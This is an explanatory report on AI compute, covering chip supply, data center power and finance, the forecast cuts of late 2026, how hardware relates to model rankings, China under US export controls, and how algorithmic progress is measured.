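Construction plans suggest that the largest data center will grow somewhat more slowly too. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus as the largest operating site, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The largest site on its list of future record-holders was Meta's Hyperion, which was expected to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If construction finishes on time, the computing capacity of the largest site will grow 2.7× a year.

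### Why the estimates are uncertain

Using the formula C ≈ 6ND requires knowing a model's parameters and training tokens, and developers of closed models rarely publish them. Outsiders then have to estimate compute from the number of chips, as OpenAI did for some systems in 2018, and guess some of the inputs. If an analyst knows the number of chips, but only knows that training took two to four months and that the chips did useful work at 30% to 50% of their peak speed, the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest.

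This makes it hard to tell whether training compute is still growing 5× a year. One Epoch AI summary lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, fourteen months later, is only 1.9 times as high. At 5× a year, the record would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth slowed sharply, or developers have trained larger models that have no public estimate. The estimates can also conflict, as those for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra do. The 5× rate is therefore good evidence about growth from 2020 to early 2025, but much weaker evidence about growth in 2026.

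Chip sales are easier to estimate, because Nvidia and other listed companies publish their revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 422,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90% interval of 356,000 to 501,000. It calls part of its data on Amazon's chips "more speculative" and warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's chips too literally.

Converting these chips into H100-equivalents is also a problem because the conversion uses peak arithmetic speed, which chips rarely reach and which often isn't what limits their performance. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of chip performance to 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory. The tests covered running AI models, where bandwidth often matters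 more than arithmetic speed. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has 1.5 times the peak arithmetic speed of a rack of the earlier GB200s, but the same memory bandwidth.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's sales data counts it as only 0.15 of an H100, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is far more useful for running models than that figure suggests.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The 4.6× growth in capacity to run agents comes from this index. The 2.6× figure covers the same chips over the same year but counts only peak arithmetic on 8-bit numbers.

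### Packaging, memory and wafers

An AI chip goes through several stages before anyone can use it, and a shortage at any stage limits the total number in use. A manufacturer, usually Taiwan's TSMC, makes the processors on slices of silicon called wafers. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that data can move quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base, with connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board. The finished chip still needs a buyer, a building to house it and electricity to run it.

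In 2023 the main bottleneck was packaging. That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company was short of packaging capacity, not chips, and expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. TSMC expanded packaging quickly because a packaging line is simpler to build than a factory for advanced processors. Memory then became scarce. By October 2025 the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix had sold all the memory it expected to make in 2026.

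Wafers were a weaker limit in these years, because AI processors took up a small part of TSMC's advanced production and TSMC could shift capacity from phone chips. Shifting capacity became harder as AI orders grew. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that customers saw TSMC's silicon as a tighter bottleneck than electricity. New factories take years to build, so TSMC cannot fix a wafer shortage as quickly as a packaging shortage.

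Even so, output rose sharply during 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, because the newer chips were also more powerful. One supplier's quarter is too little to establish a trend, but it shows why a limit on the number of chips restricts computing power less than it might seem to, since better designs get more computing power from the same number of packages.

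### The compute crunch of 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI asked whether demand for running AI models was outgrowing the chips available. It estimated supply as if every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 were running the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again. Epoch AI assumed that each stage takes as long as the slower of two processes, the arithmetic and the movement of data. Operators can overlap the stages, so that chips do the arithmetic for one group of users while they read memory for another. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack serving B users at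 once then needs

time in milliseconds = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

With fewer than about 870 users, memory speed limits total output. Adding users raises output because one reading of the weights serves all of them. Above that number, arithmetic speed is the limit, so adding users makes everyone wait longer without raising total output.

After adjusting for the speeds that chips reach in practice, Epoch AI estimated that the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for prompts of this length. The estimate fell to 6 billion for 25,000-token prompts, which are typical of coding agents, and to 500 million for 128,000-token prompts.

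Demand was much harder to estimate. Epoch AI combined an estimate of about 30 million software engineers worldwide with a survey in which 47% of developers used AI daily, which gives about 14 million daily users. If each used as many tokens as the average Meta employee, they would need roughly 200 million output tokens a second. Demand could reach 4 billion tokens a second if everyone used the allowance of up to $300 a day that some Apple engineers reportedly have, but that figure is based on a spending limit rather than measured use.

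Total token use was growing about 10× a year and supply 3.4×, so demand was rising 2.9× a year relative to supply. At that rate, demand would overtake the supply for 25,000-token prompts in under five months if it started at 4 billion tokens a second, or in more than three years if it started at 200 million. For 128,000-token prompts, the higher demand figure was already eight times the supply. Epoch AI describes the crunch as "likely near", which fits the middle of this very wide range.

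Prices are more direct evidence of a shortage. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy times. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not meet demand.

The shortage may have eased since then. Epoch AI later estimated 4.6× growth in capacity for agents, up from the 3.4× it assumed in May. The token counts also include output from small models, which need much less hardware than Kimi K2.6, so they overstate growth in the demand for chips. Such shortages matter for training too, because developers can usually use the same chips for training and running models, and have to choose how to divide them.

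### Power and construction

Chips can't run without a powered building to put them in. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked such buildings. Wei's remark about silicon came only two months later, which suggests that different companies faced different limits at the same time.

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Better chips reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, about 3× a year, while Epoch AI estimates that their computing power grew about 4× a year. Each gigawatt supported the computing power of around 500,000 H100 chips at the start and 900,000 at the end.

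Announced projects are a poor guide to how much power will be available. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reports that US developers have asked utilities for over a terawatt of connections for large users, twice as much as in December 2025. Most of these requests are highly speculative, and developers often make them without financing, grid studies or equipment orders. SemiAnalysis therefore rejects counting such projects as 2026 capacity and then reporting them as late. Cancelling projects that were never going to be built doesn't reduce the number of chips in use.

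Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) cites two signs of slower construction. The research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 25 gigawatts of new US projects in the last quarter of 2025, about half the previous quarter's total. The property company CBRE found 6 gigawatts under construction in North America's main data center markets at the end of 2025, down from 6.4 a year earlier. Wood Mackenzie's figure includes speculative plans and follows an exceptional quarter. CBRE's figure counts real building sites, but some of the largest AI data centers are outside the main markets, in places such as Abilene, Texas, and New Carlisle, Indiana.

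Later in 2026, delays became serious enough to change forecasts. SemiAnalysis's November revision accounted for delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US capacity, three times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Finance and the forecast cuts of late 2026

By autumn 2026, money had become the limit that worried forecasters most. Epoch AI estimated that the New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. Total investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company that invests more than its operating cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

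Chipmakers have tried to bring in other investors. Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion over time. SiliconANGLE pointed out that the agreements were not yet final, and that outside money can pay for construction without creating customers for what is built.

On November 13, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that the forecast for 2026 hardly changed, but the forecast for 2027 fell by 19% to $627 billion and the one for 2029 by 41% to $796 billion. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives slower growth in AI developers' revenue, tighter financing and construction delays as reasons.

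SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecast for 2027 to 2030 by about $1.6 trillion, or roughly a third, mostly because it expects memory to get cheaper and Nvidia's profit margins to shrink. It cut its forecast for the area of processor silicon that manufacturers will ship from 2026 to 2030 by only 17%, according to 钛媒体's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*, a Chinese news report. A forecaster who lowered expected computing power by as much as expected spending would therefore exaggerate the slowdown.

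The revised forecast still implies that sales of computing power will grow much more slowly than they do today. Spending would rise about 14% a year between 2027 and 2030. If a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, sales measured in H100-equivalents would grow 1.5× to 1.7× a year, compared with 2.5× now. Falling prices could raise that rate.

SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts again in December, according to *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. SemiAnalysis now expects 38 gigawatts of new AI capacity outside China in 2028, down from 50.5. It also lowered its forecast of accelerator spending that year from $758 billion to $590 billion, which is below its figure for 2027. It estimates that AI developers added $35 billion of annual revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and $33 billion in the third,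 and may add only $20 billion to $25 billion in the fourth. Customers are using more tokens, but prices are falling, and the market for AI coding tools is close to saturation.

These forecasts are unstable. SemiAnalysis made its November cut only 11 days after publishing the previous version, and the December report gives $726 billion for 2027, while the figure reported in November was $627 billion. The forecasts also show supply still growing, but more slowly. Adding 38 gigawatts in one year would expand capacity by an amount on the same scale as all the AI computing in the world in mid-2026.

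### The headroom argument

Leading developers can temporarily increase their computing power faster than the world's chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. The rest served other AI companies, image and video models, scientific work, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

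Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute. They quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, so they grow 33% faster than the total. After t years their share is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

| Years from start | Share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

The two developers' share of total AI compute doubles in about two and a half years and would reach 100% after 5.6 years. Well before then, they would have to outbid every other user of AI chips. Once they hold nearly all the compute, their supply can grow only as fast as the total, so its growth falls from 4× a year to 3×.

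The date is sensitive to both growth rates. If the world total grows 2.5× a year, in line with recent sales, the two developers reach it after 3.4 years. If their own growth also slows, they take longer. Five developers that already hold 45% of the total would reach it in 2.8 years at the original growth rates.

Developers may not be able to use all of this headroom, because cloud companies have committed much of the remaining compute to other customers under long contracts. A developer can sometimes buy access, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. But final training runs use a small part of a developer's compute. The largest run could therefore keep growing quickly for some time after growth in the developer's total compute slowed, though this would leave less compute for experiments and customers.

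Without headroom, developers could keep growing 4× a year only if the whole industry grew that fast. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.3× to 1.5× a year, so investment would have to rise 2.7× to 3.1× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach $19 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030, around a fifth of the world's present output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

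The stock of AI chips would keep growing even if spending on them stopped rising. Suppose the world has 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 33 million of them added that year. If spending then stays flat and each dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, the stock would grow 1.8× in 2027, 1.6× in 2028 and 1.5× in 2029. This is why Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow rather than hit a sudden "wall".

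### Earlier predictions of a ceiling

In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey concluded that the rapid growth in AI compute could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years unless the economy changed drastically. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year, and Carey compared the rising cost with what companies and governments could plausibly pay.

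The trend ended sooner than that, and for a different reason. GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas tenfold growth would have meant several hundred times as much. Nobody had come close to spending the sums that Carey treated as the limit. Growth then resumed at a slower rate. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra, the highest known figure rose about 6,700-fold in nine years, or 2.7× a year on average.

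In *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly calculated that, if the old trend continued, training the largest model would cost as much as the output of the US economy by about 2026. They concluded from this that the trend had to break, and expected progress to depend more on efficient algorithms. At Epoch AI's price-performance figures, GPT-6 Astra's training compute would cost about $700 million, tens of thousands of times less than US output.

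Both papers were right that tenfold growth could not last, but when one rate of growth becomes unaffordable, growth at half that rate can still continue for years. Developers went on to train models with far more compute, so it would have been a serious mistake to read the papers as predictions that compute would soon stop mattering.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Its central estimates were about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for power, 9 × 10^29 for chip production, 2 × 10^30 for training data and 3 × 10^31 for delays in passing data between chips. Power was the tightest limit, so the study concluded that training compute could probably keep growing 4× a year until 2030, allowing a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

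It is too early to judge that conclusion, but parts of it have held up. The study projected that single sites would have between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, and New Carlisle had already reached about 1.1 gigawatts by 2026. It also identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacles to making more chips, and both have been in short supply. Training compute would have to grow about 3.5× a year from GPT-6 Astra's estimated level to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. That is slower than the 5× trend but much faster than the growth in chip sales that SemiAnalysis's revised forecasts imply. The study does not forecast whether developers would be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would require.

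## Do developers with more hardware build better AI?

Comparing developers at a single moment is another way to test whether hardware drives AI progress. If it mostly does, the developers with the most chips should have the best models, and developers who can't get chips should fall behind.

### The five largest American developers

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ranks their models with an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows the top of the ranking in mid-November.

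A hardware gap is easier to judge as a length of time. Suppose a developer has 1/k of OpenAI's compute, puts the same share of it into training and uses equally good methods. At the earlier example's 17.5-fold annual growth in effective compute, the developer's models should trail OpenAI's by

lag in months = 12 × ln k / ln 17.5

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Lag implied by hardware | Hardware news from 2026 | Intelligence Index |
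|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | None | Plans to spend $50 billion on compute, triple the 2025 figure | GPT-6.2 Astra: second, at 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | 0.4 months | Google expects its cloud business to take just over half of its AI compute | Gemini 4 Carbon: third, at 60 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | 1.6 months | Rents Colossus 1 (about 300,000) and part of Colossus 2 from xAI | Claude Fable 5.2: first |
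| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | 2.3 months | Meta's Prometheus site reached about 760,000 | Muse Wonder: 44 |
| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | 4.4 months | Colossus 2 reached 1.11 million, shared with Anthropic and Cursor | Grok 4.6: 61 in August, on older tests |

The implied lags are all under five months. Developers release models so often that a recent launch can offset a lag of that length, so the ranking of these five developers might not follow their chip counts even if hardware mattered a great deal.

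The ranking also changes quickly. In August xAI had the fewest chips of the five, yet Grok 4.6 was only two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). In September a version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 available only to selected partners came third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Artificial Analysis then replaced several of its tests, and Google's best score on the new version of the index rose from 50 in late October to 60 three weeks later.

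Meta's position depends heavily on the test. In Artificial Analysis' September results for coding agents (2026), Muse Spark 1.3 scored 54, while the two leaders scored 62. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports a score of 44 for Muse Wonder, but this doesn't show that Meta's models got worse, because Muse Wonder is a different model and was scored on the newer tests.

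Anthropic is the clearest mismatch between hardware and AI quality. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, when OpenAI had 384,000 and DeepMind 420,000. The 2025 estimate for Anthropic is less certain than OpenAI's because it relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors how much electrical power it thought Anthropic had. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, which suggests an even larger gap. The gap may have closed by late 2026, since Epoch AI cites forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of that year.

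### What a company owns and what its researchers get

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost three times as many as OpenAI used. About 3.4 million were running, and Google Cloud took half of those, partly for outside customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind got 46% of the running chips, with a range from 32% to 67%. Meta owned 2.3 million but used much of that fleet to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI laboratory got a share of about half, with a range from 33% to 80%, and admits that this assumption is rough.

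Serving customers also takes chips away from research. OpenAI split its 2025 spending about evenly between the two, which would leave roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training, so it was closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute. DeepMind may have had about a million H100-equivalents for research, though Epoch AI infers this from a line in Google's accounts that also includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy.

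Meta's results are still hard to explain by hardware alone. By late 2024 Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, when Anthropic's whole fleet was equivalent to about 209,000 H100s, but Meta did not take the lead. In 2025 it hired researchers on enormous pay packages and spent $15 billion to bring in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. By September 2026 its models were near the top of one ranking. Meta's chip supply also grew over that period, so the new staff can't explain all of the improvement, but the company evidently thought it needed more than chips.

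xAI went further and rented hardware to a competitor. Its deal with Anthropic for the Colossus sites dates from May 2026, as Cleanview reports from SpaceX's stock-market filing. Colossus 1 alone was equal to about half of xAI's fleet at the end of 2025. At up to $15 billion a year, Anthropic would pay more than twice its entire cloud bill for 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may be well above the market rate.

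xAI was expanding quickly elsewhere, so the deal is weak evidence that it had more chips than it could use well. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the site doubled from 556,000 H100-equivalents in April to 1.11 million in June, and Grok 4.6 came out two months later. The deal shows that the chips were worth more to Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve, than to xAI, which had built the data center. It doesn't show that xAI could have given up frontier hardware.

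### Good models pay for chips

Anthropic could afford the deal because its models were selling. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The capability came before the hardware, so anyone who compared Anthropic's chips with its test scores at the end of 2026 would overestimate how much the chips had contributed.

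*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a forum essay, argued that investors were unlikely to fund a frontier training system for a company without impressive achievements in AI. It estimated that such a system, with 100,000 of the newest chips, cost $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024 and $7 billion to $11 billion in 2025. According to the essay, only five companies had frontier training compute and were trying to build AGI.

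Google and Meta are a better test of what hardware does on its own, because advertising pays for their chips whether or not their language models succeed. Together they owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so if chips were enough to produce the best model, these two companies should have found it easiest. Neither ranked first on the Intelligence Index in August, September, October or November 2026. However, two companies are a very small sample, and neither gave its AI laboratory all of its compute.

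### China under US export controls

Export controls give a sharper comparison, because the shortage comes from government policy rather than from weak models or poor sales. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links between chips than the H100 but did arithmetic almost as fast. New rules in October 2023 covered the H800 too, and Nvidia brought out the much weaker H20. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory. It stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer.

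The Trump administration loosened the policy further on December 8, 2025, when it announced that it would approve sales of the H200. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that worry about competition from Huawei was part of the reason. McGuire compared Huawei's chips and production with Nvidia's and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became the best-known example used to argue that hardware matters less than people thought. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.79 million hours of H800 time, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so at roughly 6 FLOP per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 ×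 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about twelve times as much computation, and V3 did as well or better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

The compute figure is believable. Dividing the FLOP by the reported chip hours gives about a third of the chip's peak speed, which is normal for a large training run. The price is easier to misread because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek itself noted, along with salaries and the cost of buying the chips. If the final run used 12% to 23% of DeepSeek's research and development compute, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, all of that compute would have cost $25 million to $45 million.

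V3 is also weak evidence about what a developer can do without American chips, since DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, which could legally be sold to China until late 2023. The export controls limited how many good chips DeepSeek could get, but they hadn't forced it to train on Chinese chips.

### Huawei's chips and the Horinger data center

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Even if each chip had matched an H100, which none did, the 2025 output would have been less than half of OpenAI's fleet. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the processors, and many are defective, partly because SMIC can't buy the best equipment under export controls.

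Memory is a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving its output about 100 times Huawei's.

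*Epoch AI's Huawei Horinger* describes a large data center in Inner Mongolia whose chips Huawei owns. Epoch AI tracks the site with satellite images and counts a building as operational when, for example, the fans on its cooling towers are turning.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, August 2026 | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
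| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kilowatts | 0.85 kilowatts |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| Projected H100-equivalents | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute. Each unit of compute at Horinger costs about two and a half times as much to install and uses about two and a half times as much electricity. But Horinger is only one site, and the comparison doesn't measure how much compute any Chinese developer has.

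Chinese developers also have other chips. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models but has no plans to train on them. Some Western chips arrive illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, which includes the buildings, that sum would pay for about 93,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger holds.

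### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a measure of China's lag, though a rough one because Chinese companies also keep some models closed.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At that rate, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close, so the lag could be four to seven months, depending on the method.

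Artificial Analysis found a larger gap when it changed its tests in October. On the old version, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind the leader, but its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not yet published the model's weights. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

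The new version relies more on private questions, which developers can't prepare for. It also has more scientific work, where the open-weight models did worst. On a test of research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Either change could have widened the gap. But Kimi had the highest score of any model on one of the nine tests, which gives agents tasks to do at a computer's command line.

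Higher spending per task explains some of the leaders' advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task. But spending can't explain most of the gap, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 a task, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32 or 33 at $0.60.

### What a lag of a few months implies

Chips can still be important when the lag is short, because effective compute at the frontier grows so fast that even a very large hardware gap amounts to a lag of a year or two. By the lag formula, a developer with equally good methods and a fourteenth of the leader's training compute, the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2, would be 11 months behind. With a hundredth of the compute, it would be 19 months behind.

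A lag of four months corresponds to 2.6 times less effective compute, and a lag of seven months to 5.3 times less. Chinese developers' disadvantage in training compute may be that small, since a final training run uses only a modest part of a company's chips. If the disadvantage is larger, they must be making up the difference in some other way. The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain, and for a fourteenfold gap, the expected lag is 14 months if that rate is 2× a year but 6 months if it is 50×.

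Developers with less hardware can catch up in part by copying. OpenAI didn't publish its training method for o1-preview, but four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published its own method. Once other developers knew that long chains of reasoning worked, they knew where to use their compute. They can also distill a stronger model. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't tell how much it helped, but any benefit depended on compute that OpenAI had already paid for.

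The lag therefore can't show how fast Chinese developers would progress without a leader to follow, though it does show that a large hardware advantage hasn't given American companies a long lead.

### What university researchers can do with a few chips

Most university researchers have far less hardware than any of these companies. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at 3 or less out of 5. Eight H100s running for a year at 40% of peak speed perform about 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. At that rate, they would take about 9,400 years to match the training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

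Universities have therefore almost stopped producing leading models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that companies made nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before. Yet universities were still the largest source of highly cited papers. Researchers with few chips can study small models, design tests, find flaws in published results and make existing methods more efficient. For example, Khandelwal and colleagues found settings that would train a billion-parameter model on 4 GPUs in 18 days, when the original developers had used 64 GPUs for 3 days.

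They can also build on models that companies have paid to train. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), a group led from Stanford trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, and the resulting model outscored o1-preview on two sets of competition mathematics problems. This training would have achieved little without the much larger amounts of compute that went into Alibaba's and Google's models.

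### Leading and following

A follower needs less compute than a leader even if its methods are no more efficient. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, so a competitor that knew exactly how to train the same model could avoid most of that spending. No competitor knows that much, but published papers, open weights and the leader's products reveal part of it.

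Every developer that has recently led in AI had a lot of hardware. Anthropic had the top model on the Intelligence Index from August through November 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI led Epoch AI's index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic with 164. Both companies had more than a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Among companies with that much hardware, more chips didn't reliably mean a better model, as Google and Meta show. A large supply of chips seems necessary for competing at the frontier, but less useful for predicting which company will lead.

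Leads have also become short. According to Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The leading group's compute therefore matters more than any one company's share for forecasting when AI will first reach a given level of ability. The success of developers with fewer chips suggests that others will reach that level soon afterwards, but it is no reason to think the leaders could have got there first with fewer chips.

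## How much progress comes from better algorithms, and do those depend on hardware?

The basic formula for a hardware-based forecast adds algorithmic progress to hardware growth as if the two were independent. If they are independent, AI would keep improving even if developers stopped adding chips, but if better algorithms depend on hardware, a chip shortage would slow both. To find out, researchers have tried to measure how fast algorithms improve and to trace the improvement to particular inventions.

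### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and track how much less compute it takes to reach it each year. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition by rebuilding popular open-source networks and measuring how much training each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. By 2019 the required compute had fallen 44-fold, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year (cited in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*). If hardware performance had doubled every two years, it would have improved only 11-fold over the same seven years. Cotra later drew on Hernandez and Brown's result for the "Bio Anchors" report.

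The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how fast the compute needed to reach several levels of accuracy on ImageNet fell. At 60% accuracy, a little below AlexNet's, it halved every 7.7 months. At 88%, near the best results of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would mean an efficiency gain of more than 200,000× a year. Such implausible rates arise when only a few models reach the chosen level and they appear close together. In a similar case from 2025, described by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute. Sustained for a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million×.

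Ho and colleagues avoided picking a single level by fitting one formula to many models at once. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers had reported results on standard sets of text, and started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. They then let better methods act as if they increased the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

effective parameters = N × e^(pt)

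effective data = D × e^(qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and p and q are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D in the scaling law with these effective quantities and fitted p and q to the models' losses. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(p+q) each year even if developers use no more hardware.

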